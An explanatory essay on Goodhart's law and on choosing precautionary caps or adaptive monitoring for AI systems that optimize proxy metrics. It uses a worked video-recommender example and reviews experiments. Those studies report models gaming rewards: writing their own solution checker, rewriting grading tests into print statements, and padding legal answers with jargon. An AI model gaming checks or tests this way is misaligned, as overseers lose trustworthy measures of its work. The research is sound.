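# Precaution or adaptation: policy for AI systems that optimize proxy metrics when the gap from the real goal may grow smoothly or break at a threshold

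## Proxies, optimization pressure and the choice between precaution and adaptation

Developers build many AI systems to raise a number that stands in for a goal they cannot measure directly. A maker of school software may train for test scores, and a video platform for watch time. Developers pick such a number because it ordinarily rises and falls with the goal, but it can stop doing so when a system pushes it hard. The people who run or regulate the system then have to decide how hard to let it push. They can set a limit in advance, or they can let it run, watch what happens and correct it. The right choice depends in large part on whether the gap between the number and the goal grows gradually or opens suddenly at a level nobody knew beforehand.

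A hypothetical video platform trains a recommender, the model that picks each viewer's next clip, to raise watch time. Watch time is the *proxy*, the measurable quantity that the system optimizes. The *target* is the goal people care about, which the proxy stands for. Here, the target is that viewers get something worthwhile from the time they spend. *Optimization pressure* is how hard the platform pushes to raise the proxy. The platform can add pressure by training for longer, picking the model with the highest watch time from a larger batch, spending more compute, or paying bonuses to teams whose changes increase watch time.

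At low optimization pressure, the proxy and the target improve together. The recommender stops offering cookery clips to people who never cook, watch time goes up, and viewers are better off. Once the platform has used up the easy improvements, it has to add watch time in other ways, such as cliffhangers, clips that make people angry, and autoplaying videos that keep people up later than they intended. Watch time still rises, but viewers do worse. *Divergence* is the loss in the target caused by optimizing the proxy.

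### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

Goodhart's law takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say that later writers have stretched the remark until its meaning is perhaps ambiguous, and they distinguish four mechanisms. In their set-up, a regulator cares about a goal G but sees only a metric M, and allows only states of the world in which M reaches some cutoff. Raising the cutoff is the simplest way to add optimization pressure.

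- Regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for the error in the score, so the recommender with the best watch time in a one-week test is partly just lucky.
- Extremal: hard selection moves the system into unusual conditions where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when minutes that meant enjoyment at one hour a day mean something else at seven.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention changes the path that linked proxy to goal, as when the platform switches on autoplay and clocks up minutes with nobody in the room.
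- Adversarial: other people with goals of their own exploit the proxy, as when video makers pad their clips to collect more minutes.

The mechanisms often occur together. They matter for policy because they do not all produce the same kind of gap.

### Two shapes of divergence

Regressional error is the mildest kind. Manheim and Garrabrant write the metric as the goal plus random noise, M = G + noise. If the goal and the noise are normally distributed around zero, with variances τ² and σ², a state with score m has an expected goal value of m·τ²/(τ² + σ²). The expected shortfall is m·σ²/(τ² + σ²), which grows linearly with the score. With equal variances, half of any score is noise on average. Under these assumptions, the expected goal value still rises with the score, but more slowly, so regressional error alone disappoints people more than it harms them. It is always present because no real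 metric is exact.

Extremal error comes in two forms, and the distinction between them is close to the one on which the policy choice depends. In one, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, someone has fitted too simple a relation to a limited range of data, such as a low-degree polynomial whose missing higher-order terms were small in the observed range. Suppose the goal is really G = M − 0.01M², but the regulator believes G = M. At M = 1 the error is one per cent of the score, and no one would notice it. At M = 50 it is half the score, and at M = 100 the goal is back at zero. The error grows at an increasing rate, but without a jump.

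The other form is a change in regime. Here G equals M plus one constant up to a boundary a, and M plus a different constant above it. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with the relation between height and wind speed, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. A regulator cannot work out the constant above the boundary from the relation below it, even after learning that relation perfectly.

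*Smooth divergence*, then, is divergence that grows gradually with optimization pressure, so that small steps bring small losses. *Thresholded divergence* stays small up to some level of pressure and then jumps, and that level is the *threshold*, which people usually do not know beforehand. With x for pressure and L for loss, the simplest curves of each kind are

$$L(x) = kx^2 \quad \text{(smooth)}$$

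$$L(x) = 0 \ \text{for}\ x \le T, \qquad L(x) = D \ \text{for}\ x > T \quad \text{(thresholded)}$$

where k sets how fast the smooth loss grows, T is the threshold and D is the size of the jump.

The loss in these curves has to be the loss that people bear, not the statistical gap between proxy and target, because that gap can widen smoothly while the harm arrives all at once. *Notes Towards a Science of Ecological Management* (Holling, 1974) explains how this happens in nature. An ecosystem has several possible equilibria, each with a region around it inside which the system absorbs shocks. Years of small interventions can shrink that region without visibly changing the numbers that managers track. The first signal comes when a shock that the system would once have absorbed, perhaps an ordinary swing in the weather, tips it into a different state. Holling blamed this process for the collapse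 of most freshwater fisheries in the temperate world.

*Expect the Unexpected* (1979), from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre in Austria, describes a plainer case from forestry. For decades, forest managers in parts of North America and Europe put out fires. They did well by that measure, but a little more brush built up under the trees each year. Large conifers have thick bark and survive normal fires, but a fire fed by all that brush burns hot enough to kill them over wide areas. The platform could fail in a similar way. Its recommender might steadily reduce each viewer's sleep, by a few more minutes every month, until large numbers of viewers fall ill or abandon the service within the same few weeks.

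Conversely, if the two constants in the regime-change formula are nearly equal, the relation between proxy and goal breaks at the boundary, but hardly anyone is worse off. Finding out which curve a real system follows requires experiments that measure the loss directly.

### Precaution and adaptive management

Environmental policymakers have argued for half a century about how to act before such questions have answers, and they have developed two traditions, precaution and adaptation. The English phrase "precautionary principle" translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly "the principle of taking care beforehand". *Precautionary principle*, by Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, distinguishes it from cleaning up after damage and from preventing damage that is reasonably probable. Precaution also covers cases where knowledge of the damage, its causes or its likelihood is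 incomplete. Bobbert (2025), in *Environmental damage, climate change and the precautionary principle from an ethical perspective*, finds a version of the principle in the West German government's first environmental programme, of 1971, and in the country's 1974 air-pollution statute. Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen, in a chapter of *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* (1994), traces it to German social and legal thought of the 1930s and its ideal of good household management.

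The principle reached international politics in 1992 with the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. In Principle 15, governments agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This commitment is fairly mild, since it applies only to grave threats, covers only cost-effective measures, and does not assign the burden of proof. The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), agreed by scientists, activists and officials in Racine, Wisconsin, went a good deal further. It called for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even where cause and effect were not fully established, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

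Rio's logic would let a regulator with plausible evidence of grave harm restrict the video platform's recommender without waiting for proof. Wingspread's would require the platform to show that more optimization pressure is harmless before adding any. German law lies somewhere between the two. According to the Umweltbundesamt, the state can act on plausible signs of a risk, the party causing the concern must then refute them, and the response, which can range from a demand for information to a ban, must be proportionate.

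A *precautionary policy* for AI systems, drawing on both texts, limits optimization pressure before anyone has shown harm and requires evidence before anyone loosens the limit. The limit is called a *cap*, and the *safety margin* is the distance between the cap and the best estimate of the threshold.

The other tradition, adaptive management, grew out of work on fisheries, forests and pests, much of it at IIASA. Holling, Bazykin and colleagues (1978) set it out in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*. Holling chose the word "adaptive" after reading about the Managua earthquake, where survivors got more help from their extended families than from the city's formal services (Holling and Sundstrom 2015, *Adaptive Management a Personal History*). The method assumes that managers will have to change a policy. They monitor its effects from the start, include monitoring and repairs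 in the budget, and use surprises to improve the next version. Under an *adaptive policy* for the platform, managers would act, monitor the target (for example, with surveys of how viewers are doing, and not only minutes watched), and revise the policy on a set schedule or when a trigger is met.

Walters (1986), a fisheries ecologist, used the method to argue against caution in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*. The usual advice was to regulate harvests very conservatively while researchers worked out how fish or forests behave. Walters asked how anyone could then make the observations needed to predict the effects of a larger harvest. He proposed learning from management itself, through "actively adaptive, probing, deliberately experimental policies". The same objection applies to a cap on AI systems. A platform that always keeps pressure low collects no data about higher levels,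 and its estimate of the threshold may be no better after ten years than on the first day. The 1978 book contains a related warning, which IIASA later quoted in *Adaptive Environmental Management*, that when people remove surprise from a system, they can "forget" that limits exist "until it is too late".

But nobody in this tradition thought trial and error was always safe. Holling argued in 1974 that it had served people well because they could detect the consequences of a step quickly, a mistaken step did only minor damage, and other options stayed open afterwards. He thought modern interventions had grown large enough to break these conditions, so trial and error was becoming dangerous. He also thought that waiting until people knew enough could not be the solution.

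In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, a blog post that followed the paper with Garrabrant, Manheim (2018) argues that regressional error is unavoidable when a system optimizes a fixed, imperfect metric without constraint. A safe system therefore needs a cap on its optimization power, an adaptive policy in which people keep adjusting the metric through oversight or further training, or both. Manheim expects similar strategies to work against extremal error if people can detect a change of regime, and advises against moving too fast into untested territory without an outside check.

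The post is more pessimistic about causal error. If a government kills the birds that eat its crops, it may discover only later, when the damage appears, that the birds also ate insects. Manheim thinks such mistakes will show up more in deployment than in tests, sometimes after long delays. He also thinks that limiting a system's predicted impact will not catch them, because the prediction relies on the same faulty causal model. These are one author's provisional judgements, untested by experiment, but they suggest that a developer cannot choose one remedy and ignore the other.

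### The hypothesis, and a platform to try it on

An obvious rule would be to use an adaptive policy when the proxy diverges smoothly from the real goal and a precautionary one when it diverges at a threshold. If the divergence is smooth, a platform that optimizes slightly too far suffers a small loss, detects it through monitoring and steps back. If there is a threshold T, monitoring detects no problem until the platform crosses T and suffers the full jump in loss.

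But the shape of the gap settles only one of Holling's three conditions, that mistakes be minor. Whether other options stay open depends on reversibility. A crossing is *reversible* if its damage ends once the platform reduces the pressure. Viewers who lost some sleep can catch up, but a local newspaper that closed because its readers moved to the platform will probably not reopen. Whether people detect the consequences in time depends on the *detection delay*, the time between crossing a threshold and being able to see that it was crossed. If the delay is short and the crossing is reversible, it might be acceptable to find a threshold by crossing it. If the delay is long, even smooth divergence becomes dangerous, because the platform is judging today's pressure by losses that an earlier, lower pressure caused.

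A numerical version of the platform makes it possible to check the rule. In each period the platform chooses a pressure x, which brings its viewers a benefit of

$$B(x) = 10x - 0.5x^2$$

in arbitrary units of well-being. Early pressure does the most good. The benefit peaks at 50, when x = 10, and then declines, as it would if viewers got tired of ever finer tailoring. Against the benefit stands a loss from divergence, and the platform does not know which of two worlds it is in.

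In the smooth world the loss per period is 0.1x². In the threshold world it is zero up to T and 100 per period above it, with T equally likely to lie anywhere from 4 to 12. In the threshold world, a pressure of 4 is therefore certain to be safe and any pressure above 12 is certain to cross. The loss from a crossing is twice the most the platform can gain per period. Crossings are reversible in this basic version, so the loss stops when x comes back below T. T also stays fixed, which is a simplification because, according to Holling, accumulated pressure can lower a threshold.

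At x = 4 the benefit is 32 in both worlds, but the loss is 1.6 in the smooth world and zero in the threshold world. A platform whose surveys measure well-being to within two units could not tell from that reading which world it was in.

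## Finding out which shape the divergence has

A real developer knows even less than the platform, because nobody gives it two formulas to choose between. It can still narrow the question down, because a sudden break is more likely with some proxies and systems than with others, and trials can measure the loss at the levels of pressure people are willing to try.

### Where each shape comes from

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) use geometry in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* to explain why training on a proxy reward often helps the target at first and harms it later. They describe a system's strategy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Each strategy is then a point in a many-dimensional space, and the possible strategies together fill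 a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and a strategy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction.

The proxy and the target are two directions with an angle between them. If the angle is less than 90 degrees and training starts inside the solid, moving in the proxy direction also improves the target. Eventually the strategy reaches a face of the solid and cannot go further that way. Training then moves along the face in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest, which may lead away from the target.

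Suppose the video platform has three useful clips and six cliffhangers to fill a viewer's evening. Each of the nine adds one unit of watch time. A useful clip also adds one unit of well-being, while a cliffhanger takes away half a unit. Training on watch time adds both kinds at the same rate, so after three of each, watch time is 6 and well-being is 1.5. The useful clips then run out, and training keeps adding cliffhangers until watch time is 9 and well-being is back at zero.

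The slope of well-being changes suddenly here, but well-being itself does not jump. One cliffhanger too many lowers it by half a unit, so the divergence is smooth but starts late. Jumps are more likely when people compare finished systems, because full optimization ends at a corner of the solid. In a small example with two situations and two actions, Karwowski and colleagues show that changing the proxy past a critical angle switches the end point from one corner to another.

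They also measured how often the true reward rises and then falls. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states, paired each true reward with a series of increasingly inaccurate proxies, and trained at many levels of optimization pressure. The true reward fell back from its peak in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. Because these were randomly generated toy problems, the figure can't be used to estimate the rate among deployed systems, but it shows that a drop is common and not inevitable.

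The geometry also gives developers a warning that doesn't require measuring the target. As training goes on, each further change in the strategy raises the proxy by less. If a developer can put an upper bound on the angle between proxy and target, it can calculate how small that gain may get before some target within the bound starts to fall, and stop there. In the experiments this rule prevented the drop every time. It also gave up, on average, between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any target within the bound would lose. The guarantee fails if the true angle is larger than the developer's bound.

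The largest errors in the proxy also affect the shape of the divergence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from the same formula as Manheim and Garrabrant, in which the metric equals the goal plus an error. They find that the effect of keeping only the highest-scoring options depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rare as they get larger. With normally distributed errors, the goal keeps improving, though the correlation between score and goal among the selected options slowly fades. With exponentially distributed errors and a goal that has a maximum, the goal levels off as selection continues. With power-law errors, where errors many times the usual size keep turning up, the goal rises and then falls sharply.

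A cruder example shows why. Suppose the platform has a million clips whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The watch-time score equals quality, except that for one clip in a thousand a fault keeps the counter running after the viewer has left and adds 100 points. The correlation between score and quality across all clips is 0.994. If the platform shows only the top tenth or the top hundredth of clips by score, their average quality is about 95. But every clip in the top thousandth is faulty, and their average quality is 50, the same as for clips picked at random.

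A high correlation in ordinary data gives little protection against extreme selection. For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough rule: with a correlation of 0.9, selection should be no narrower than about the top 49 per cent, and with 0.99, no narrower than the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top one per cent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. These results assume that the size of the error is unrelated to the goal. Without that assumption, El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected goal falls without limit even though the error averages zero. They built this worst case deliberately, so it shows that such a fall is possible but not that it is likely.

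Thin-tailed errors suggest that the divergence is smooth, while heavy-tailed errors suggest something closer to a threshold. In the bounded example, the true goal's value starts to fall at about the point where proxy scores exceed the highest value the goal can take. A regulator could likewise look for scores too high for any honest performance to explain.

### Experiments that show smooth curves, and experiments that show jumps

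The best-known measurements of a smooth curve come from language models, which developers often train against a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens to real quality as a developer pushes the reward model's score up. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in place of human judges and treated its judgements as the target. As proxies, they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 comparisons that the large one had labelled.

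They applied pressure by two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They measured how far either method had moved the model's answers from those of the starting model by the KL divergence, a standard statistical measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and wrote d for its square root. The target score R then followed

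$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad \text{(best-of-}n\text{)}$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) \quad \text{(reinforcement learning)}$$

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and each proxy. α sets how fast the target improves at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization pulls it back.

Both curves rise, peak and decline without a jump. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. It loses one per cent of its peak gain at ten per cent past that distance, a quarter at fifty per cent past, and all of it at twice the distance. The reinforcement-learning curve declines more slowly, losing only 11 per cent at fifty per cent past its peak. If real systems behaved like this, a developer who watched the target could overshoot slightly and step back with little loss.

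The curves also predicted well. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and still held when tested up to n = 60,000. β changed smoothly as proxies got larger, so the peak could be forecast for a given size of proxy. But the two methods used up KL divergence at very different rates, so a safe level for one would not be a reliable guide to the other. The models tested were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and the paper warned that more capable ones might bring phase changes that break the trends.

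Later work extended the smooth pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies training methods that have no separate reward model. When GPT-4's judgements stood in for the real goal, the formula from reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically that a rise followed by a decline is unavoidable for a broad class of methods that select among a model's answers, including best-of-n. They also offer an algorithm that looks for the setting at which to stop trusting the proxy.

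*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine faulty proxies across four simulated tasks: road traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. The researchers trained agents of increasing capability on each proxy, mostly by making the networks larger, and scored the agents on the true reward. Five proxies led to a lower true reward, and four of those five showed a phase transition, a level of capability at which the agent's behaviour changed in kind and the true reward dropped sharply.

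In one traffic task, the goal was to shorten commutes and the proxy was the cars' average speed. Small networks let a car merge from the ramp, which slowed the others a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp for good. Average speed rose because the many cars on the main road no longer had to brake, but the passengers on the ramp never reached their destination. Nothing in the small networks' results pointed to this, and the authors conclude that extrapolating visible trends will not catch every case.

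They marked these transitions on plots of separately trained agents of different sizes, so a very steep but continuous fall between two neighbouring sizes would look the same as a jump. The difference hardly matters to a regulator if no one tests the sizes in between. These results probably differ from the language-model curves because the systems have different kinds of alternatives. A language model can drift towards slightly longer or more flattering answers, but a car either merges or blocks the ramp, and a network does no harm until it is good enough to find the second option.

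Recent experiments on *reward hacking* in programming tasks look more like the traffic case. In reward hacking, a system collects the reward through a loophole without doing the task. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained two small language models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, in 325 runs on programming problems that contained a loophole. In most runs, the instructions mentioned but did not show a function that would check the solution, so a model could write its own version and pass. *SimHack* defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the loophole.

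They found that the rate of hacking before training did not determine the onset. A model that cheated more often at the start could take much longer to reach the point where cheating dominated. Changing the learning rate (how far each step moves the model), the number of answers sampled per problem or the order of the problems shifted the onset. Putting easy problems first, a common practice, led to an earlier onset than many other orders. The onset varied even when they reran the same recipe with new random numbers.

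A test of their simulator shows how large that spread is. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict onsets for eight recipes on the larger one. Its predictions missed the median onset by 11.3 per cent on average, while predictions from five real runs of the same recipe missed the median of five further runs by 23.5 per cent. One of the eight recipes shows zero error for both methods, possibly because none of its runs reached onset before training ended. Without that recipe, the errors are about 13 and 27 per cent. A developer who locates a threshold from a handful of runs may therefore be wrong by about a quarter on the next run, even without changing the recipe. The researchers also knew their loophole in advance and could label every answer, which a developer cannot do for a loophole they have not noticed.

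In *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026), attempts to cheat fell before successful cheating jumped. Wu and Tang let two models of 3 to 4 billion parameters rewrite the tests that graded their code. For roughly the first 10 training steps, the models often rewrote the tests but failed, because their own code could not pass the new tests either. From about step 10 to step 25 they mostly went back to honest attempts, so an auditor checking at step 20 would have seen cheating in decline. After that they returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with statements that merely printed a message, and cheating took over.

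The pattern held for both models across five random seeds. When training ended, one of them cheated on 99.9 per cent of test problems. With the permission removed, it solved only 1.2 per cent, compared with 15.2 per cent for the same model trained without the permission. The researchers then limited how many correct answers could earn a reward at each step, and the tighter the limit, the sooner cheating returned. With easier problems, one of the models never returned to cheating. This suggests that a threshold depends partly on how much reward a model can still earn from honest work, which a developer can measure. The evidence comes from small models and a deliberate loophole, and the researchers say they do not know how far it extends.

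A proxy can also be useless from the start. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, using a proxy that rewarded more citations, more legal jargon and longer answers. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training, while the true reward wavered around zero throughout.

The true reward stayed nearly flat while accuracy collapsed, because it gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. On 320 test questions, the model was right half the time before training and gave no proper answer a tenth of the time, for an average reward of 0.10. After training, it was right 7.2 per cent of the time and gave no proper answer 89 per cent of the time, for an average of 0.035. On a smaller test set, accuracy had already dropped from 50 to 33 per cent between steps 15 and 45 of 476. The experiment used a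 single random seed. The answers had also grown so long that many hit the length limit before reaching the required final line, so the model may have been cut off rather than trained not to answer, though a lawyer would get no answer in either case.

### Tests a regulator can run, and how each can mislead

In a *stepped-pressure trial*, the developer raises the pressure a little, holds it there long enough for harm to show, measures the target, and only then decides on the next step. In the smooth world of the worked example, the platform's loss would be 1.6 at x = 4, 2.5 at 5 and 3.6 at 6. Its surveys can be off by two units either way, so it can be certain that a loss is real only once the loss exceeds four units, at about x = 6.3. In the threshold world, the chance of crossing T before reaching that pressure is 29 per cent.

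Better measurement at a safe pressure can replace some of the riskier tests at higher pressure. If the survey errors are random and independent, the average of sixteen surveys at x = 4 is off by about half a unit, which is enough to tell a loss of 1.6 from zero. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the surveys share.

What it cannot do is rule out a threshold further up. A system can have both shapes at once, with a small loss that grows steadily and a jump waiting at some higher level, and a developer who has fitted a beautiful curve to the steady part knows nothing about the jump. A flat record is no better. Suppose the platform has raised x to 8 without any loss. A threshold at 8.1 and a threshold at 80 both predict exactly that record, so it cannot count in favour of either. It eliminates thresholds below 8 and leaves the relative odds of all the others as they were. What anyone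 should think about the next step therefore depends on what they assumed about T before the trials began:

| Assumption about T before any trial | Chance that the step from 4 to 5 crosses T | From 8 to 9 | From 10 to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely anywhere from 4 to 12 | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| Same risk in every step, on average 8 units above the starting point of 4 | 11.8% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
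| Long tail, with a 4/x chance that T lies above x | 20% | 11% | 9% |

Each figure assumes that no earlier step has crossed T. Depending on the row, the same clean record makes the next step more, equally or less dangerous. Someone who argues that all has gone well so far is assuming something like the last row and should have to defend that assumption.

*Untouched control groups* help separate the system's effects from changes in the target that have other causes. The platform could leave a random tenth of its viewers on the old recommender and compare their well-being with everyone else's. This is the best way to attribute a loss to the system, but it only detects harm that reaches one group and not the other. If the local newspaper closes because most of its readers have moved to the platform, viewers in the control group lose it too, and the comparison shows no difference. A small pilot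 also misses harm that depends on how many people use the system. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simple simulation, recommendations gradually change what the user likes, and over-optimization harms the user in a way that no test on past data could reveal.

*Independent measurement of the target* means measuring it by a method that the system cannot influence and the proxy does not reward. Wu and Tang did this when they tested their models' coding without giving the models access to the tests. Sahoo and Shenk's score for detecting answers that merely look lawyerly was not independent, because it relied on the same features as the proxy, chiefly length. After training, nearly every answer scored close to the maximum, so the score no longer distinguished between them. An automatic check for plausible case names passed all twelve it found in one set of answers, although several were garbled or incomplete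 and nobody had looked them up.

A measure can also lose its independence. If the platform surveys viewers every month and keeps whichever version of the recommender gets the best survey results, it is optimizing the survey. After enough rounds the survey is another proxy, and selection can favor versions that score well because of errors in the survey.

A regulator might instead compare a new system's behaviour with that of an older one it trusts, and investigate when they differ. Pan and colleagues tried this on five of their traffic and epidemic tasks, with detectors that measured how differently two agents acted in the same situation. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a harmful agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. Each detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one task. The detector that did best on the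 epidemic task scored 88 per cent there but 57 per cent on one of the traffic tasks, and nobody would know beforehand which kind of task they were facing.

*Early-warning statistics* come from ecology and climate science. A stable system recovers from small disturbances, but it recovers more slowly as it approaches some kinds of threshold. Suppose a share *a* of any disturbance to the viewers' average well-being remains a week later, and new random disturbances with variance σ² arrive every week. Then the correlation between one week's reading and the next is *a*, and the variance of the readings is σ²/(1 − *a*²). If *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the variance grows from 1.3σ² to 10.3σ². An auditor could watch for readings that swing more widely and stay off course for longer, even while their average looks fine. These changes might be a sign of the shrinking region of safety that Holling described.

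The method works only for thresholds that a system approaches by gradually losing stability. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points: Early warning and wishful thinking*, examined an ice-core record of abrupt warmings during the last glacial period and concluded that random fluctuations had probably pushed the climate from one state to another. Such jumps are very hard to predict because the system doesn't lose stability beforehand. The same may well be true when a language model comes across a loophole during training. A rare behaviour starts to earn reward, without any equilibrium losing stability. In the experiment on rewritten tests, the share of cheating fell before it rose sharply.

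The track record of these statistics probably also makes them look more reliable than they are, because researchers usually test them on systems known to have collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, simulated systems that had collapsed purely by chance and found that the usual statistics raised alarms unusually often in them. Anyone who counts such cases as successes will overrate the method and be too reassured when it raises no alarm. Suppose the next step has an even chance of crossing a threshold, and the test raises an alarm before 60 per cent of crossings and in 20 per cent of safe cases. If it raises no alarm, the chance of a crossing is still one in three. Someone who believed, from past collapses, that the test catches 95 per cent of crossings would put that chance at 6 per cent.

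### A short checklist

An auditor can put the following questions to a developer, roughly in this order.

- Does anyone measure the target by a method that the system cannot influence and the developer does not select on? If not, the shape is unknown, whatever the other answers are.
- Did the target improve when the proxy first rose? If it did not, as with the legal questions, there is no safe level of pressure to look for and the developer needs a different proxy.
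- Could a capable system raise the proxy by a completely different route, such as editing the tests or blocking the ramp? If so, the developer should plan for a threshold even when every measurement so far looks smooth. If nobody can think of such a route, that is only weak reassurance.
- Are the highest proxy scores too good for any honest performance to explain? If so, the errors probably have a heavy tail, and people should inspect the top cases by hand before selecting any harder.
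- Has a measured loss grown gradually over several steps? Then divergence is smooth within the tested range, and small further steps inside that range are reasonable. The curve is no evidence about levels above it.
- Do repeated runs turn at about the same level? If they do not, the safety margin has to be at least as wide as the spread between runs, and a new training recipe needs a new measurement.
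- Is the record simply flat? Then nobody has found the shape yet, and the developer should write down what it assumes about the threshold, and why, before it takes the next step.

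## If divergence is smooth: monitoring and stepwise correction

If the video platform finds no sign of a threshold using that checklist, it can raise the pressure a little, see how viewers are doing, and correct. The corrections will lead it to the best pressure, so it does not need to know that level in advance. How well this works depends on what the platform measures, how quickly the readings arrive and how strongly it reacts to them.

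### The loop, step by step

The U.S. Department of the Interior, which manages large areas of federal land, published a technical guide to adaptive management in 2009. The guide divides the process into a set-up phase, in which the people involved agree on objectives, possible actions, predictive models and a monitoring plan, and a repeating cycle of deciding, monitoring and assessing. For a system that optimizes a proxy, the process has six steps.

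1. *Choose a measure of the target that the optimizer is not rewarded on.* The platform can survey its viewers' well-being. It may use the survey to set the pressure x, but not to pick between versions of the recommender or to decide anyone's bonus.
2. *Set a baseline.* The platform surveys viewers before it changes anything, and writes down what it expects to see next. If the loss is 0.1x², well-being at x = 7 should be 40.6. If the loss is 0.2x², it should be 35.7. The department regards such explicit predictions as part of what separates adaptive management from trial and error.
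3. *Fix the review interval.* It has to be long enough for the effect of the last change to show, and short enough that the system is still much the same when the result comes in. US officials can see how one year's hunting rules affected ducks before they set the next year's. Foresters may wait decades for the same kind of answer.
4. *Decide in advance which reading triggers which change.* Nie and Schultz (2011), in *Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management*, compare triggers to traffic lights. Green means that planned activity can go on, yellow calls for a slower pace or more protection, and red marks a legal limit that nobody may cross. The platform might agree to move x up or down by a fixed share of the measured gain, and to go straight back to x = 4 if well-being reads more than four units below the baseline, which survey error alone could not explain.
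5. *Adjust*, by the agreed amount and on the agreed date.
6. *Record what was learned.* Johnson and Pine, in *Governing for Learning*, recommend a "living decision record" that managers update in every cycle with the objectives, models, actions and outcomes, and the reasons for any change. It protects the programme when staff leave.

### How far to move at each review

In the smooth world, viewers' net well-being per period is the benefit minus the loss:

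$$W(x) = 10x - 0.5x^2 - 0.1x^2 = 10x - 0.6x^2$$

The marginal gain in well-being from a little more pressure is 10 − 1.2x per unit. It reaches zero at x = 8.33, where well-being peaks at 41.7. A platform that ignored the loss and went on to x = 10 would still get 40, only slightly below the peak.

The platform cannot see these formulas, but it can estimate the marginal gain. It gives half its viewers a pressure one unit above the current level and the other half a pressure one unit below, compares their well-being, and divides the difference by two. At x = 4 the two groups would report 35.0 and 24.6, a marginal gain of 5.2. Suppose the rule is to move by half the measured marginal gain. With accurate readings, the platform goes through these steps:

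| Review | Pressure x | Marginal gain | Net well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.00 | 5.20 | 30.4 |
| 1 | 6.60 | 2.08 | 39.9 |
| 2 | 7.64 | 0.83 | 41.4 |
| 3 | 8.06 | 0.33 | 41.6 |
| 4 | 8.22 | 0.13 | 41.7 |

Two corrections bring well-being within 0.3 units of its maximum. Small mistakes near the peak do little harm, because well-being falls short of its maximum by 0.6 times the square of the distance from 8.33. An overshoot of one unit lowers well-being by 0.6, or about 1.4 per cent. The language models that Gao and colleagues tested had similar room for error around the peaks of their curves.

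The share of the marginal gain by which the platform moves is the *correction factor*, written g. If e is the distance between the current pressure and 8.33, one correction changes it to

$$e_{t+1} = (1 - 1.2g)\,e_t$$

With g = 0.5, each correction leaves 40 per cent of the distance to the peak. With g = 0.83, one correction closes it almost completely. With a larger g, the platform overshoots the peak. It still converges as long as each overshoot is smaller than the last, which requires g below 2/1.2, or about 1.67. Above that, the overshoots grow. With g = 1.8 and a start at x = 8, a third of a unit from the best pressure, the platform moves to 8.72, 7.88, 8.85 and 7.73.

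Late readings cut the limit in half. If the reading at each review describes the previous period, the distance follows

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - 1.2g\,e_{t-1}$$

Once 1.2g exceeds a quarter, this equation produces swings whose size changes by a factor of √(1.2g) each period. They die out only if 1.2g is below 1, so g has to stay below 0.83, the factor that worked perfectly with prompt readings. With late readings and g at 0.83, the platform raises the pressure from 4 to the best level, 8.33. But the next reading still reflects viewers' lives at x = 4, so the platform adds another 4.33 and reaches 12.67. The pressure stays there for one more period, comes back down through 8.33 to 4, and then repeats the cycle indefinitely.

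The cautious rule, g = 0.5, settles under a one-period delay, but only after overshooting to 10.24. The limit on g falls to 0.52 if the readings are two periods late and to 0.37 if they are three periods late, at which point the cautious rule fails too. A correction rule tuned on quick effects, such as complaints, is therefore unsafe for slow ones, such as lost sleep or lost friendships. The platform can use a smaller g and accept slower progress. The Interior Department mentions another remedy for time lags. A model that forecasts a distant end point should also predict the values along the way, and managers can base their reviews on those.

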